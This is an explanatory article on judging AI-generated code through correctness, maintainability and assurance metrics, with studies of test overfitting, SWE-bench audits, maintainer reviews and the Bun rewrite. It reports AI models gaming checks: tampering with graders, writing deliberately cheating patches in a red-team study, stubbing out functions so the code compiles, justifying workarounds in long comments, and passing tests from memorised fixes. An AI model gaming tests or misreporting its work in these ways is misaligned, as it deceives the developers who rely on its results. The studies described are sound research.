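# Assessing the maintainability and correctness of AI-generated code with software assurance metrics

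## What do correctness, maintainability and software assurance mean for code?

AI-generated code is code that a large language model writes, usually in response to a request in ordinary English. These models first learn to imitate large collections of existing code, as described in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025). Developers then typically train them further by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding them for programs that pass tests. Language models now write a large share of new code, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of AI-generated code.

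People also use tests to rank models, usually by pass rate, the share of tasks on which a model's code passes all the tests that come with the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repair tasks from real software projects, Kadam reports a pass rate of 97% for the leading system as of 1 September 2026. Pass rates this high hardly distinguish one strong model from another, and they don't measure whether the next programmer can read the code. Software engineers had terms for the qualities that pass rates don't measure long before language models wrote programs, though people often use those terms loosely.

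### Specification and correctness

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. Some are formal, written in the notation of logic or mathematics, but many more are a few sentences in an email or a prompt. A program is correct if it does what its specification requires on every input the specification permits.

Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. A programmer in a hurry, or a model, might produce this:

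```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function gives the right answer for 2000, 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, but the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. A tester who remembered that century years are special but tried only 2000, the most familiar one, would miss the error.

A test suite is a finite set of trials, each pairing an input with the result the tester expects. The specification covers far more inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need roughly 585 years to try them all. Testers therefore pick a sample of inputs, and passing those tests is good evidence about the untried inputs only if the testers chose the sample well.

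A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produces the international standards for software quality. In a draft vocabulary for those standards, ISO/IEC (2026) states that testing cannot find all faults and that one fault can cause several apparently different failures. A fault is the defect in the code, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that somebody sees. The missing century rule is a single fault, but it could make a calendar show 29 February 1900 and, much later, make a payroll system pay for a day in 2100 that does not exist.

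A program can also match its specification and still do the wrong thing, because the specification was wrong or incomplete. In a discussion of security in *Software Assurance Measurement*, Woody and Ellison (2017) separate the problem of establishing that the requirements describe the right behaviour from that of establishing that the finished product satisfies them. This separation matters a good deal for generated code, where the specification is often one line of English. The request "Write a function that checks for leap years" doesn't mention centuries, but most people would still call the function above incorrect because they read the calendar rule into the request.

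The current ISO/IEC quality standard, ISO/IEC 25010, allows that reading. It defines functional correctness as a product's capability to provide accurate results for its intended users, and places it under functional suitability, which covers implied as well as stated needs (ISO/IEC, 2023). Research on generated code tends to use "correctness" more narrowly. Kadam, for instance, measures it with tests. This is practical, but "functionally correct" in a study of language models therefore usually means "passed the tests".

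### Maintainability

ISO/IEC 25010, whose second edition appeared in November 2023, divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, maintainability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, flexibility and safety.

The standard defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. arc42, a site that collects definitions of software qualities, reproduces the notes to this definition. According to these notes, modifications include corrections, improvements, adaptations to new requirements and the installation of updates. Under the same notes, maintainability can mean either an inherent capability of the product or the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. A tool can examine the program text for signs of the inherent capability, but learning about the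 experience requires watching maintainers at work or looking at how long the work took.

Older and competing definitions focus more on the work that maintenance takes. arc42 quotes a 1978 definition by McCall that equates maintainability with the effort needed to find and fix an error in a running program. It also quotes a technical report by Kazman and colleagues, who measure the work needed to modify, test and maintain the software and acknowledge that the amount may depend on the skill of whoever does it. That dependence matters more now that coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands on their own) also maintain software. The ISO/IEC notes list only people as maintainers (support staff, business staff and end users). For generated code it makes sense to count programs too, and code that an agent can change easily may still be hard for a person to change.

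The standard splits maintainability into five sub-characteristics. The meanings in the table follow the wording of a companion draft on measurement (ISO/IEC, 2026), and the examples are invented.

| Sub-characteristic | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | A change to one component has limited effect on the others | Switching to a new date format means editing one file, where a tangled program would need edits in twenty |
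| Reusability | Parts of the product can serve in more than one system | The function that checks postal codes works in the shop and in the billing system without edits |
| Analysability | Maintainers can assess the impact of a change, diagnose a failure and find the part to modify | A clerk reports a wrong invoice total, and a programmer finds the line responsible in minutes |
| Modifiability | Maintainers can change the product without introducing defects or lowering its quality | A new tax rate takes one new entry in a list, and the old invoices still come out right |
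| Testability | Testers can design and run an objective test of whether the product meets a requirement | A function receives today's date as an input, so a test can hand it 29 February at any time of year |

Researchers have not given these characteristics equal attention. When Sun and colleagues sorted 109 papers on the quality of generated code by characteristic, security accounted for 33.6%, maintainability for 17.2%, readability (which they counted separately) for 12.9% and modularity for 1.7%. Modularity probably receives little attention because many benchmarks ask for a single function, which has few components to separate. The practitioners in their two industry workshops put maintainability and readability first. Kadam approaches maintainability through analysability and modifiability, and translates these into observable features of source code: naming, structure, complexity, documentation,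 idiomatic style, and code smells, which are patterns such as duplication that programmers take as signs of poor design.

### Idiomatic and brittle code

Idiomatic code follows the customary forms of its language and of the project it belongs to. Both halves of this Python snippet print a list of names:

```python
# Unidiomatic
i = 0
while i < len(names):
    print(names[i])
    i = i + 1

# Idiomatic
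for name in names:
    print(name)
```

Both versions produce the same output. A Python programmer can understand the second at a glance, but in the first they must check that the counter starts in the right place and advances each time through the loop. Conventions also vary between projects. If every other file in a project sends its messages through a logging library, a bare `print` is out of place there, even if it is normal in Python generally.

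Brittle code works on the cases somebody tried and breaks under small changes in the input, the requirements or the surrounding code. Suppose a shop stores its orders as lines of text, with a product, a quantity and a price between commas:

```python
def price(line):
    return float(line.split(",")[2])
```

The function correctly returns 1.5 for the line `apple,3,1.50`. If the shop later adds `"apple, red",3,1.50`, the comma inside the product name shifts the fields after it by one place, and the function returns the quantity, 3.0, without crashing or showing an error. Inserting a new column before the price would cause a similar problem. A more robust version would split the line with Python's `csv` module and look up the price by column name.

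Whether the brittle version is incorrect depends on the specification. If product names may contain commas, the function has always been incorrect. If the specification forbids commas, the function is correct now but will become incorrect if somebody relaxes the rule. Brittleness can therefore be a problem of correctness or of maintainability. Idiomatic code can also contain errors, as the leap-year function above does even though it is short, conventional and easy to read.

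### Static analysis and running the code

There are two basic ways to examine a program. In static analysis, a tool examines the program's text without running it. Dynamic analysis, such as ordinary testing, runs the program on particular inputs and compares its output with the expected output.

Each catches errors that the other misses. Here is a function that adds a delivery fee:

```python
def amount_due(total, country):
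    if country == "Norway":
        fee = 12
    return total + fee
```

If every test uses a Norwegian address, every test passes. A static analyser can follow the path where the condition is false and warn that `fee` may have no value when the last line uses it, even if nobody has thought of a Swedish customer. However, an analyser would not flag `year % 4 == 0` in the leap-year function, because the line breaks no general rule of good programming and the tool does not check code against the rules of the calendar. A single test with the year 1900 would expose that error.

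An analyser checks a program's text against general rules, so it can cover parts that no test ever reaches, but it raises some false alarms. A test checks behaviour against a particular expectation, which somebody has to supply. The ISO/IEC vocabulary makes a related distinction between structural measures of how a product is built and behavioural measures of what it does in use. Length and complexity are structural measures, while the rate of failures during testing is a behavioural one.

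### Software assurance

A glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *software assurance* in two ways. The first is the level of confidence that software functions as intended and is free of vulnerabilities, whether deliberate or accidental. The second, attributed to a NASA standard, is a planned and systematic set of activities that ensures software and the processes behind it conform to requirements, standards and procedures. A NASA handbook connects the two definitions by saying that the activities provide the confidence.

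Assurance, in its useful sense, is confidence justified by evidence that somebody else could inspect, not just the confidence a programmer may feel after watching twenty tests pass. Gathering that evidence costs money. *Critical Code* (2010), a National Academies study of defence software, put assurance at 30 to 50 percent of total costs for most software projects. It concluded that the prevailing methods, mainly testing and inspection, still fell short for many critical and even routine systems. Checking code was therefore a large expense even before language models began to write it.

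For code, the evidence comes in three kinds, and they support different claims.

Code measurements are numbers that a tool computes from the program or its tests. The ISO/IEC draft on measurement includes code coverage, which is the share of the program's statements, branches or other elements that the tests exercise. It also includes the share of modules with acceptable cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code. The draft leaves each project or organisation to set its own complexity threshold, so two suppliers can both report that all their modules pass while using quite different limits.

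Code either follows a coding rule or breaks it. A rule might forbid a function from calling itself, or require a default case wherever a program chooses between alternatives. The MISRA guidelines for safety-related C and C++ are a well-known set of such rules. ISO/IEC also measures conformity as the share of modules that obey the required rules. The value of that measure as evidence depends on whether the rules suit the system.

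Records of development and checking show who or what wrote the code, which requirements it was written from, which reviews and tests it went through, and what happened to the problems found. Under NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), assurance plans count as quality records, and assurance organisations keep reports, metrics and analyses for later reference. One of the standard's definitions of an audit is an independent examination of a work product to assess whether it complies with specifications, standards or contracts. An auditor can hardly do that for code with no record of its history.

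Black (2010), a computer scientist at NIST, divided assurance differently, treating it as a function of process quality, the assessed quality of the software, and execution resilience, which is roughly how well the running system withstands trouble. Process quality corresponds to the records, while measurements and rule conformity both fall under assessed quality. Resilience depends heavily on the environment a program runs in, so it is mostly a property of the system around the code.

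The leap-year function does well on much of this evidence. It has one path, the lowest possible complexity, and a single test covers every statement. It would pass most sets of coding rules. A record of a colleague's review would add some confidence, and considerably more if it showed that the colleague had checked the function against the calendar rule.

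## Why does optimising for passed tests yield working but poor code?

When developers train a model on programming tasks by reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each task and a grader runs the tests on every attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. In the simplest version, the reward for a program p is

R(p) = 1 if p passes all the tests, and 0 if it fails any of them.

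Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers on such rewards. They recommend test results as the main signal for writing, translating and repairing code wherever tests exist. Published methods vary the formula. For instance, one grades its penalties, and another adds a bonus for good reasoning only after the program has passed. The formula above does not measure whether a passing program is easy to understand.

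### Equal rewards for unequal programs

Suppose the tests for a leap-year function cover 1996, 2000, 2001 and 2004. Here are three programs a model might write, including the earlier function without the century rule, now called `by_four`:

```python
def full_rule(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

def by_four(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def lookup(year):
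    return year in {1996, 2000, 2004}
```

| Program | Four tested years | Reward | 1900 (untested) | 2024 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `full_rule` | all right | 1 | right | right |
| `by_four` | all right | 1 | wrong | right |
| `lookup` | all right | 1 | right | wrong |

The reward is 1 in every row, but between 1801 and 2200, `by_four` is wrong for 3 years and `lookup` for 94. Both are examples of test overfitting, in which code passes the available tests but fails on other inputs covered by the same specification.

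A fourth program might implement the full rule in thirty lines of nested conditions, with variables named `a`, `b` and `c`. It would be correct for every year and would also earn 1. Adding 1900 and 2024 to the tests would take the reward away from `by_four` and `lookup`, but the thirty-line program would keep it. More tests can make the reward a better measure of correctness, but not of readability.

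Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, scores each attempt at a task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, of which two are `full_rule`, four are `by_four`, one is `lookup` and one fails a test. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each of the seven passing programs scores about +0.38 and the failure scores about −2.65. Training reinforces each passing attempt equally, so `by_four` gets the most reinforcement in total because it occurs four times. If all eight attempts pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task, even if all eight are `by_four`.

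The reward therefore does not favour one passing program over another, so the model keeps writing the kind it was already likely to write. This does not by itself show that training on tests makes code worse. The code will be poor only if the model already tended to write poor code and the reward fails to correct this, or if something else in the training pushes it towards poor code.

### Other proposed causes

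One possible explanation is that a typical training task ends, and the model gets its reward, once the code passes the tests. The reward therefore doesn't reflect how hard the code would be to change later. A programmer who writes a muddled function, by contrast, may have to change it next month, when the muddle will make the work harder. This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture. Testing it would mean training two copies of a model on the same tasks and requiring one of them to return to its own solutions and extend them.

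Imitation is another plausible cause, though it's hard to say how much of the poor code it accounts for. Models first learn from existing code, which includes plenty of hasty work. They presumably learn to write some hasty code themselves, and a pass/fail reward doesn't penalise hasty code that passes the tests.

The term "length bias" covers two mechanisms, one of which comes from training on human preferences. Many developers also train models this way. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. If people tend to pick the longer answer, the second model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. Researchers have documented this tendency for chat answers. In code, the same tendency might produce unnecessary comments, error handling and helper functions, but this is conjecture.

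The other mechanism is in GRPO, which in its original form divides each attempt's contribution to training by the attempt's length in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. If two failed attempts both score −1, each token gets −0.01 in a 100-token attempt but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages long failures less. Among successful attempts, the same division favours shorter ones. GRPO's length bias should therefore lengthen failed attempts, and that length includes any reasoning the model writes before the code, so the bias is a poor explanation for padded code that passes. Some later versions of the method also drop the division.

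Projects also have unwritten conventions. A task description may ask for a bug fix without mentioning that the project already has a helper function for the job, or that its maintainers dislike a certain style. Tests rarely check such things. Of the causes in this group, this one has the most direct evidence, because maintainers have reviewed code that passed the tests and explained why they rejected it.

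Models can also tamper with the grader itself, which raises the score without solving any part of the task.

### Tests that accept wrong code

Most measurements of weak tests come from SWE-bench Verified and similarly built training sets. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees, both those that the human fix made pass and older ones that should still pass.

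Several researchers have asked whether patches that pass such tests behave like the human fix (the "reference fix"). *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites three earlier studies as showing that plausible patches often diverge from the reference fix, including *Investigating test overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed et al., 2025).

In his first experiment, Rajan asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the issue. He then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on further inputs to compare their behaviour. For 11 of the tasks (22.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs.

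These figures are somewhat inflated. The attacking models could see an excerpt of the reference fix, and when Rajan withheld it, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%. A patch can also differ from the reference fix and still be valid. If only differences on inputs that the issue mentions count, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt shown. The tasks came from only two of the 12 projects. The models were also told to cheat, so the results show what the tests permit, which may be far from what models do when asked to fix a bug.

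The second experiment gets closer to ordinary behaviour. SWE-smith, a public collection of programming tasks, includes 5,016 records of an agent at work, which its makers used to train a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept each record because the agent's patch had passed the tests, so the tests decided what the model would learn to imitate. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes:

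- 530 patches (60.7%) behaved differently on at least one input.
- 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the issue describes.
- 60 (6.9%) were wrong fixes in the judgement of a reviewing model. The other 109 differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, or unclear.

A second reviewing model agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and called another 32 wrong, which puts the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled these cases, and all the reviewing models came from one family. Still, the wrong fixes Rajan describes sound like ones a human reviewer would reject. In one, a registry that should load 589 components loads 400.

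In R2E-Gym, another public training set, the same procedure found 26 wrong fixes among 485 patches (5.4%). One of them sets a web cookie for every subdomain exactly when the option is supposed to prevent it. A third set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, had 9 wrong fixes among 384 patches (2.3%). Two of those 9 came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work that the human developers had included in the same change, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward.

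Estimates of this kind depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of another benchmark, DeepSWE, and confirmed 12 as wrong (0.9%). TestJack, a tool that writes extra tests for requirements a patch may have broken, refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts it examined on DeepSWE. The models and attempts were different, and Rajan's rule was much stricter. He counted a patch as wrong only if running it showed a difference on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed. He treats his figure as a lower bound, and the true rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

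It is also unclear how much damage weak tests do in training. A model trained on data in which 7% of the fixes are wrong might become noticeably worse at fixing bugs, or it might learn almost entirely from the other 93%. Rajan makes no claim about this, but cites a preregistered GRPO experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which leaky tests changed results on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. This is only slightly reassuring, because short exercises differ greatly from repairs in large projects.

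### Tests that reject correct code

Writing more tests may not solve the problem, because new tests can be wrong too. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the bad patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the human developers' reference fix. A grader using those 65 tests would have given that fix a reward of 0.

Tests written by people can have the same fault. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked any issues they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems.

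In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required implementation details that the description didn't give. One problem was to make type hints appear in diagrams generated by pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail with an import error.

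In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one problem from the mathematics library SymPy described a single missing root in a function for modular equations, but the human developers had fixed three issues in one change, and the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

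The 138 problems were the ones o3 had trouble with, where you would expect to find unfair tests, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500.

In training, a narrow test gives 0 to clear, correct programs that use a different name and 1 to a program whose author guessed or remembered the right one. OpenAI found signs of remembering on a Django problem whose tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The description doesn't explicitly ask for it, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then probed three models from different companies, and each could reproduce reference fixes or details of problem descriptions for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Models evidently retain particular passages of the code they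 trained on. This gives the imitation hypothesis some support, but it is weak evidence about whether they pick up bad style in the same way.

Kadam reports a 97% pass rate for the leading system in September 2026, which is surprising given this audit. If the figure covers all 500 problems, the system failed about 15 and so passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed problems, which the auditors considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The system could have passed some of these by guessing names and conventions correctly, but memory of the original fixes seems a likelier explanation for so many passes.

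OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to Rajan, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were also broken. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. When Rajan attacked a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired version, he still found 23 that accepted a wrong patch.

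### What maintainers think of code that passes

None of these audits measures how easy passing code is to work with. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of this question in which it showed passing patches to the people who would have to maintain them.

METR recruited four active maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. The patches came from five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5), and the main analysis used only reviews of patches that had passed the automated grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. Without being told whether a person or a model had written each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request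 changes, as they would in their normal work.

METR included human patches because reviewers are inconsistent. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches, even though all of them had already been merged into their projects. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Patches that failed the automated grader counted as rejected without review.

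After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. Each project had only one or two reviewers, so some of this variation may reflect how strict individual reviewers were.

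METR also tried a more lenient measure, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still roughly half their scores from the automated grader, so maintainers being strict about small details can't fully explain the gap.

The maintainers gave one of three main reasons when they rejected a patch:

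- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't properly fix the issue, or had bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** it fixed the issue but damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** it was verbose, say, or ignored the project's standards.

Only the last of these is about maintainability. The other two are failures of correctness that the tests missed, so the 24.2 points combine both problems that a pass/fail reward leaves open. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't work. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor quality as the only remaining problem, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

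This pattern counts against the strong version of the argument from rewards, that training on tests inevitably produces poor code, because quality improved between two models of the same family. Companies publish little about how they train their commercial models, so something besides test results may have rewarded better code. The study does support the weaker claim that a model can have a high pass rate and still write code that maintainers don't want.

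METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and thinks it likely that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. The most recent model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from late 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The review also differed from normal practice, because the projects' usual automatic checks weren't available and a maintainer might have recognised a human patch from years ago. One difference favoured the models, as METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include its own tests.

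METR reports weak evidence that the gap between the pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate is widening. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. This evidence probably deserves even less weight now that the models are a year old.

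The study also seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. METR had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automated grader, and found only one issue where the grader had rejected a valid patch. The results differ partly because OpenAI deliberately examined problems with a high failure rate, while METR's few patches came from a pilot and a later check. They also used different standards. OpenAI checked whether the tests would fail a working solution, while METR's maintainers were deciding whether to merge and could reject a working patch for its style.

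### A million lines written against an existing test suite

The patches in METR's study were small, since the human fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines on average. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude on a far larger task, rewriting Bun, the popular tool he founded for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Bun consisted mainly of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Sumner had Claude translate all of them into Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes the process. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, as he discloses at the top of the post.

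The translation took 11 days and added about a million lines. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against a version in any language. On Linux, the suite had more than 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version once it passed the whole suite on every supported platform. He estimates the cost at $165,000 at list prices, and thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year.

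The project checked its code with reviews as well as tests. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The instructions included a guide to translating Zig patterns, and reviewers compared the new files with the old ones. Unlike most programming tasks, the project had a complete existing program to serve as a specification.

Even so, the models sometimes did only enough to pass the immediate check. When Sumner asked for all the components to compile, Claude got them to compile by replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and he says the problem went away within hours. If he is right, simple instructions can do a good deal to offset an incomplete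 target, at least when somebody is watching closely enough to notice the workarounds.

By July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the translation put a necessary step inside a Rust debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the step ran during development but not in the release. Comparing the two files side by side would not help much in finding an error like that, because the code looks the same in both.

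Another regression resembles the leap-year lookup table. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the translation set the size of the list's storage blocks to 64, with a comment marking the value as a temporary stand-in. This cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272. All the tests passed, but Bun crashed on some real projects that had more files than that.

Sumner makes a fairly modest claim about the quality of the Rust code. He wanted it to look like a direct translation so that anyone who knew the Zig version could navigate it, and he put off making it idiomatic until after the release. One visible result is the amount of code marked `unsafe`, a keyword that lets programmers do things the compiler can't verify. At the time of the post, about 4% of the Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks. Most were a single line, often a call to a C or C++ library, and Bun will always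 need some of those calls.

Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which the project labels as AI-generated, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks a week after the merge and judged that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them. Seven weeks later Sumner still put the number at about 13,000, so the clean-up had apparently not got far, although he may have counted differently. More worryingly for maintainers, the audit also reported that some functions marked as safe were not. A programmer who calls a safe function in Rust should be able to assume that it can't corrupt memory, and the compiler makes the same assumption. One such case was already public. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of a report on Bun's GitHub page, a function for handling file paths could leave a reference to memory that was no longer valid, and a proposed fix would mark the function as unsafe. Tests of Bun's behaviour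 would not necessarily reveal this kind of mislabelling.

The best-known critic is Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. He is hardly neutral, since Bun had been the most prominent program written in Zig and used to donate to his foundation, but his argument in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026) doesn't depend on his neutrality. Sumner had justified the rewrite with a long list of memory bugs in the Zig version, all of which had got past the same test suite. Kelley asks why anyone should trust that suite to catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

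Calling the code "unreviewed" is unfair if reviews by models count, and Sumner says he also read a lot of it himself. Rust's compiler also rules out some of the old bugs, even if the tests miss them. Otherwise the objection seems right. A test suite developed alongside a program reflects the mistakes its programmers made or expected. Translating the program into another language introduces different mistakes, as the debugging check and the file-name limit both show.

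Kelley also complains that the original Zig code was poor, full of hacks and misused assertions. If so, a faithful translation would have carried over many of these flaws, and people would have caused some of the flaws in the Rust code.

Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics say some tests were adapted so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. These statements could both be true, because editing a test is different from skipping or deleting it. Some edits would also be legitimate. For example, one old test expected an error on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, and the Rust version failed it because it used less memory for such files and could read this one without trouble.

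The Rust version seems to work well. Sumner lists 128 bugs that it fixes, and reports that a job that used 6,745 MB of memory after 2,000 builds now levels off at about 609 MB. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to it in June, and he says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked the Claude Code program on his own machine in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. The first stable release came on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

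The new code's maintainability is much harder to judge from outside, partly because people no longer do most of the maintenance. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint about the project's delays and its more than 5,000 open change requests, Piirainen counted 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's automated account and 790 from Sumner. If that continues, it will matter more to Bun's users that Claude can easily change the Rust code than that people can easily read it.

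## What do code quality metrics calculate?

METR's maintainers judged patches by reading them, which takes hours of expert time. Nobody could have read the million lines of the Bun rewrite that carefully in 11 days. A tool, however, can compute code quality metrics from the program's text in seconds. Each metric counts something easy to count, in the hope that it correlates with something harder to measure, such as how long a programmer would need to understand the code.

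### Lines of code

The simplest metric is length, but even length has several definitions. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation of a measuring tool for Python, distinguishes three. Lines of code (LOC) include every line, source lines of code (SLOC) leave out blank lines, comments and multi-line strings, and logical lines of code (LLOC) are statements. The choice matters because programmers can lay out the same logic differently:

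```python
# Four source lines
if country == "Norway":
    fee = 12
else:
    fee = 20

# One source line
fee = 12 if country == "Norway" else 20
```

A line count doesn't reflect what the lines contain, so ten lines of simple arithmetic and ten lines of complicated conditions both count as ten. *QUPER-MAn* (Borg, Breid and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies set maintainability targets, calls the line count naive but adds that it often works surprisingly well.

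### Cyclomatic complexity

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, argued that limits on length were not enough. A program of 50 lines that consists of 25 `if` statements in a row can have as many as 33.5 million different paths, and nobody will test more than a small fraction of them. He proposed drawing the program as a graph. Each node is a stretch of code that runs straight through, and each edge is a possible step from one stretch to another. The complexity is then

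M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. This function counts the years divisible by 4:

```python
def count_by_four(years):
    count = 0                  # node 1
    for year in years:         # node 2
        if year % 4 == 0:      # node 3
            count = count + 1  # node 4
    return count               # node 5
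```

The possible steps are 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 3→2, 4→2 and 2→5. With six edges and five nodes, M = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. A shortcut is to count the decisions and add one. The decisions here are the `for` and the `if`, which again gives 3.

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of linearly independent paths through a program, which is the size of the smallest set of paths from which you can build all the others by combining them. McCabe's program with 25 `if` statements has a complexity of 26, so 26 well-chosen tests could cover such a set, but they would leave nearly all of the 33.5 million combinations of `if` outcomes untested.

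Adding or removing ordinary statements doesn't change M, and neither does renaming every variable to `x1`, `x2` and `x3`. M also doesn't depend on whether the decisions are correct. Under Radon's rules each `and` or `or` adds one, so the correct leap-year function `full_rule` has a complexity of 3 and the incorrect `by_four` has 1. The incorrect function scores better because it omits the rule that needs the extra decisions.

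Tools also differ in what they count as a decision. According to Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics*, the company's widely used analysis platform, SonarQube, adds one to the complexity score for a `catch` statement (which handles an error) in JavaScript, but its list for Java doesn't include `catch`. Radon adds one for the Python equivalent and, unless users turn this off, one for every `assert`. Complexity scores from different tools or languages are therefore not quite comparable.

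### Cognitive complexity

Sonar developed Cognitive Complexity because it considered McCabe's cyclomatic complexity a good measure of testability but a poor measure of maintainability. Campbell's *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* compares two Java methods that each have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One uses a `switch` statement to turn a number into "one", "a couple" or "lots". The other adds up prime numbers with a loop inside a loop, a condition inside both, and a jump back to the outer loop. Most programmers would find the second much harder to follow.

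Cognitive complexity adds one for each structure that breaks the top-to-bottom flow, and one more for each level of nesting around it. A `switch` counts once no matter how many cases it has, so the first method scores 1. In the second method, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2, the test 3 and the jump 1, for a total of 7.

If a programmer moved the inner loop into its own function called `isPrime`, each of the two functions would score 3. This would probably improve the code, partly because of the name, but the scores would be the same if the new function were called `f2`. The weights are also based on judgement rather than measured reading times. Campbell describes the aim as a score that seems intuitively fair.

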